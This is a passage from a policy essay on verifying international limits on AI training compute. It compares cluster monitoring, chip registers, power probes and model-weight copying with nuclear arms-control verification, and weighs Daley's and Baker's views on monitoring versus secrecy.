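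AI clusters therefore probably fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe did not include them among the 24 technologies because they left out components and production equipment. They gave semiconductors and high-performance computers a quick rating of low distinguishability and high integration. But they warned against counting the lack of treaties on these technologies as evidence for the theory, because states had seldom wanted to limit them.

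The closest precedent for inspecting general-purpose machinery may be Germany after the First World War. Allied inspectors had to find out which of about 7,000 factories were making weapons, even though many of the machines could also make civilian goods. One company disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

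### Six responses to the same ambiguity

Governments have dealt with ambiguous launchers in six main ways, and each has a counterpart for computing.

| Response | Nuclear precedent | Counterpart for compute | Does it transfer? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the platform | INF Treaty | Ban clusters above a set size | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones | Lost commercial and scientific work |
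| Count every platform as armed | START's counting rules | Count a cluster's whole capacity as training | Only for a limit on total computation | Permitted work uses up the allowance |
| Require observable differences | Markings on B-52s, conversion of the B-1B | Slow links between groups of chips, or chips suited only to inference | Partly, if inspectors can look inside | The site can't do permitted large-scale training |
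| Inspect the payload | Neutron tests, counts of covered reentry vehicles | Power probes, network taps, reruns | Partly, but much of the equipment is still experimental | Equipment, interruptions, risk to secrets |
| Watch storage and supply | Warhead bunkers, accounts of uranium and plutonium | A register of chips from the factory onwards | Well for new chips, not at all for models | Several governments and chipmakers must cooperate |
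| Accept unverified restraint | The pledges of 1991 | Public promises and voluntary disclosure | Easily, but it gives little assurance | A cheat may gain a lead unnoticed |

A ban on large clusters would be the easiest of these to check and the most expensive. To stop any single site from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year, negotiators would have to cap each site at about 7,900 chips like the H100, or about half that if operators train with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. The Abilene site has the computing power of about a million H100s. A cap set above the size of today's largest site would cost operators nothing at first, but it would let an operator using 8-bit numbers complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a day or two.

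A low cap would also encourage owners to scatter their chips among sites that are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure for the smallest site satellites can detect, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single analysis. Better methods might find smaller sites, and nobody has studied deliberate concealment enough to know how large a hidden site could be.

Counting rules worked for warheads because the danger roughly adds up, so ten warheads count as ten whether they are on one missile or ten. Training runs don't add up this way, because ten small models are not equivalent to one model trained with ten times the computation. A 100,000-chip cluster working at 40 per cent of its peak speed can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Under a strict counting rule, it would count as twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP even if it only answered customers' questions. Under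 a lenient rule that counted it as one run, its operator could carry out eleven more uncounted.

Physical differences between clusters would be easier to reverse than those between bombers. The US Air Force would have needed a major repair facility to restore the B-1B's cruise missile joints, whereas an operator could undo a limit on communication between chips by plugging in more cables.

Monitoring the supply of chips works better. Baker argues that inspectors could adapt the methods they use to account for nuclear materials, at a direct cost roughly similar to or lower than what states already accept. The machines that print advanced chips have few buyers, and Hickey suggests tracking these machines too. But chips correspond to launchers. A cluster's equivalent of a warhead is its software and data, which an operator can keep anywhere, so there is no bunker or convoy to reveal preparations.

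Unverified promises are most credible when breaking them would gain little. The United States and the Soviet Union made theirs in 1991, when both were ready to give up many of their short-range weapons. Cankaya describes the general condition for deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Without agreed verification, the chance of detecting a violation depends on what intelligence agencies happen to find. If a state expects a lead in AI to be decisive, the gain from cheating may exceed any plausible penalty, and even very good verification would then not deter it.

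### A signal that stops when the work stops

Plutonium emits neutrons whether it is in a bunker, on a launcher or in a dismantling plant, but an AI cluster's power use shows the pattern typical of training only while the cluster is training, so an inspector who arrives the day after a forbidden training run finds only ordinary chips.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. This argument is strong for judging whether a model is dangerous, but it applies less to checking how much computation a cluster did, because power and network traffic are also physical quantities that both sides can measure.

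A cluster can also be switched to a new use faster than a launcher. A Lance crew with a packed nuclear round might need hours, special equipment and trained people to prepare and fire it, while a cluster's operator only has to load another program. But the operator would break a FLOP limit only after running a training program for long enough. With 100,000 chips using 16-bit numbers, it takes about 29 days of continuous training to reach 10^26 FLOP.

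A 29-day training run gives a verifier several chances to detect it. Suppose the verifier makes one surprise check a week, and each check has a 50 per cent chance of recognising training. At least four checks would fall within the run, and the chance of all four missing it would be 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. But the whole Abilene site, using 8-bit numbers, could complete a run of the same size in 34 hours. A weekly check at a random moment would fall within that period only about 20 per cent of the time, so even a perfect detector would usually miss the run.

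A few hours' notice of an inspection can give the operator time to save the half-trained model, switch the chips to running a chatbot, and resume training after the inspectors leave. Uppsala University (2026) therefore proposes continuous monitoring as the main layer, with visits to investigate anomalies. It judges past inspection systems insufficient for AI on their own.

Computing has one advantage over launchers in that its past use can be easier to verify. An inspector cannot find out which warhead a missile carried last month unless someone photographed it or kept its paperwork. A network tap can record a cluster's traffic as it occurs, and the verifier can test samples weeks later. This works only if the taps were already in place, and it doesn't solve the problem of training that sends almost no data outside the cluster.

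The advantage also shrinks if an agreement restricts research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that such research needs relatively few chips. The research could therefore continue at sites too small for satellites to identify.

### A finished model can be copied

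Destroying a warhead leaves its owner with one fewer, but deleting a model in front of inspectors proves little because the inspectors cannot show that no other copy exists. Hickey points out that a model's weights fit in relatively small files, which makes them easy to move without detection. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could transfer a 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights in 27 minutes.

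Running the copy requires far fewer chips than training the original. About 30 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold this model with some memory left for work. A cap on large clusters would not affect a machine that small. Daley writes that detection after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The timing of detection therefore matters more than it did under the INF Treaty, when missiles discovered late could still be destroyed.

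Because model weights are easy to copy, inspections are also riskier for the operator of an AI cluster than for the operator of a launcher. An inspector who copied the weights would have a working model, whereas the American weapon designers who studied gamma rays from the *Slava*'s warhead gained only information about it.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Intuitively, better sensors should make an agreement easier. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that this is not always so, because a technology that reveals more about compliance may also reveal more that a state wants to hide. Daley applies this argument to AI and adds a feedback loop:

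1. A state fears that its monitoring data will expose more than compliance, so it limits what it provides.
2. The other state has more doubt about whether its rival is complying. Better analysis can recover some of the missing evidence, but it also makes it harder to know what else the data reveal.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

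Even summaries can reveal sensitive information. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, and failure records might show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. It could also store the data until better AI can extract more from them, so a state cannot judge the risk by today's methods alone.

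Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear test bans to show how doubt feeds demands for verification. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that this would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Knowing that muffling was physically possible did not settle how much risk to accept. A hidden training run spread over many sites could play the same role in a debate over an AI treaty.

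The power experiments show that reducing doubt can require more access. To limit how much work could be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues had to add checks such as rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own chips, which means giving the verifier that work. No verifier can do all this today, and differences in chips, firmware and cooling could distort the comparison.

### What limited disclosure can fix

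The strongest reply to Daley is that a verifier does not need to see most of what it checks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, presents new tools as a way to make AI agreements credible without forcing companies or states to expose their secrets. Such tools would have to meet a standard Daley calls "filterability", which requires that the equipment separate evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and released.

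Cankaya's design, in which only hashes and short verdicts leave the operator's site, meets much of this standard in theory. A verifier would learn far less from the hashes and verdicts than from regular reports on chip use. Cankaya also aims to keep the cost below 10 per cent, and ideally below 1 per cent, of what the monitored hardware costs, so that money would not be the main reason to refuse.

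But the design captures a lot of information. Cankaya doubts that a total FLOP count, or the split between training and inference, would be enough to detect the most important violations, so the taps record enough to identify each piece of work. The two sides can also write new tests as the rules change, and a state might reasonably worry that a narrow inspection today will become a wider one later. An unexplained mismatch would also lead to deeper disclosure under an agreed procedure, so a false alarm could bring inspectors closer to the operator's secrets.

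Warhead researchers have been able to work on a narrower question. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a test of whether a warhead matches an accepted reference. The test would record neutron counts only at selected energies, because a full energy spectrum contains so much data that the warhead's owner could hardly prove it free of secrets. Simple electronics would replace the digital equipment that both sides would otherwise have to authenticate.

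A rule on the amount of computation could lead to a similarly narrow test, but a rule against dangerous models could not, because someone has to judge what a model can do. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines cases in which checking an AI's answer needs an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It cites known limits on how quickly a verifier can check such work, even when the data need not be kept private.

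Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers have their data deleted, which conflicts with keeping it for reruns. They suggest storing only records whose hashes fall within a certain range. If the range covered 1 per cent of possible hashes, a site with a million records a day would keep 10,000, enough for 300 checks. The verifier should choose the range after receiving the hashes, since an operator who knew it beforehand could alter hidden work until its hashes fell outside the range.

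These methods would probably weaken Daley's loop for simple rules about computation. They would help less with rules about a model's outputs or capabilities, and they cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Daley likewise expects filterability to slow the loop but not stop it. He mentions recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but none involved a hostile state.

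According to a September article from Uppsala University (2026), governments will probably accept reporting rules for advanced models more readily than deep access to systems and training data, though strong political pressure could change this.

### Baker's more hopeful reading

Baker looked at the same history in 2023 and reached what he called "qualified optimism". The strongest verification systems for nuclear materials, missiles and nuclear tests had no known major failures. States had found ways to let inspectors stand near secrets without seeing them, such as covering reentry vehicles. The IAEA reported in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970.

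The IAEA's record is encouraging, though the agency was reporting on itself and successful spying could have gone undetected. Nuclear materials were also a favourable case, according to Vaynman and Volpe, because an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces or economy. An inspector at a shared AI cluster could learn much more. Baker's optimism depends on researchers first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' data.

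Baker and Daley disagree most clearly about the effect of experience. In Daley's loop, each demand for access makes the next one harder to accept. Baker finds that access often grew as states got used to it. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear sites in many countries. Governments would at first have seen surprise inspections as an intolerable violation of sovereignty, but these inspections later became an important part of the system. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can strengthen when they have the will.

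States have also tolerated more doubt than Daley's loop might suggest. In 2021 the IAEA had its strongest type of agreement in force with 132 states. The safeguards system continued to operate even though the agency had not finished evaluating whether 60 of those states had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The IAEA improved slowly, partly because it had failed in Iraq. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and other governments discovered how far it had got only after defeating Iraq in 1991. The agency then gained wider powers. Iraq had not yet built a bomb, so it was still possible to prevent one. With AI, governments might discover the gaps in an incomplete verification system only after a state had trained and copied a forbidden model.

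Daley and Baker both want preparation to begin before governments negotiate a treaty. Daley proposes short rounds of joint tests to measure what each method detects and what it leaks. Scientists spent two decades on such work when developing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban, which he considers far too slow for AI. Baker adds that inspectors gain new powers fastest where they already have some authority. Rakotoarimanga (2026) observes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that the end of New START removed the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. China never belonged to that treaty, so an American–Chinese agreement on AI would have even less to build on.
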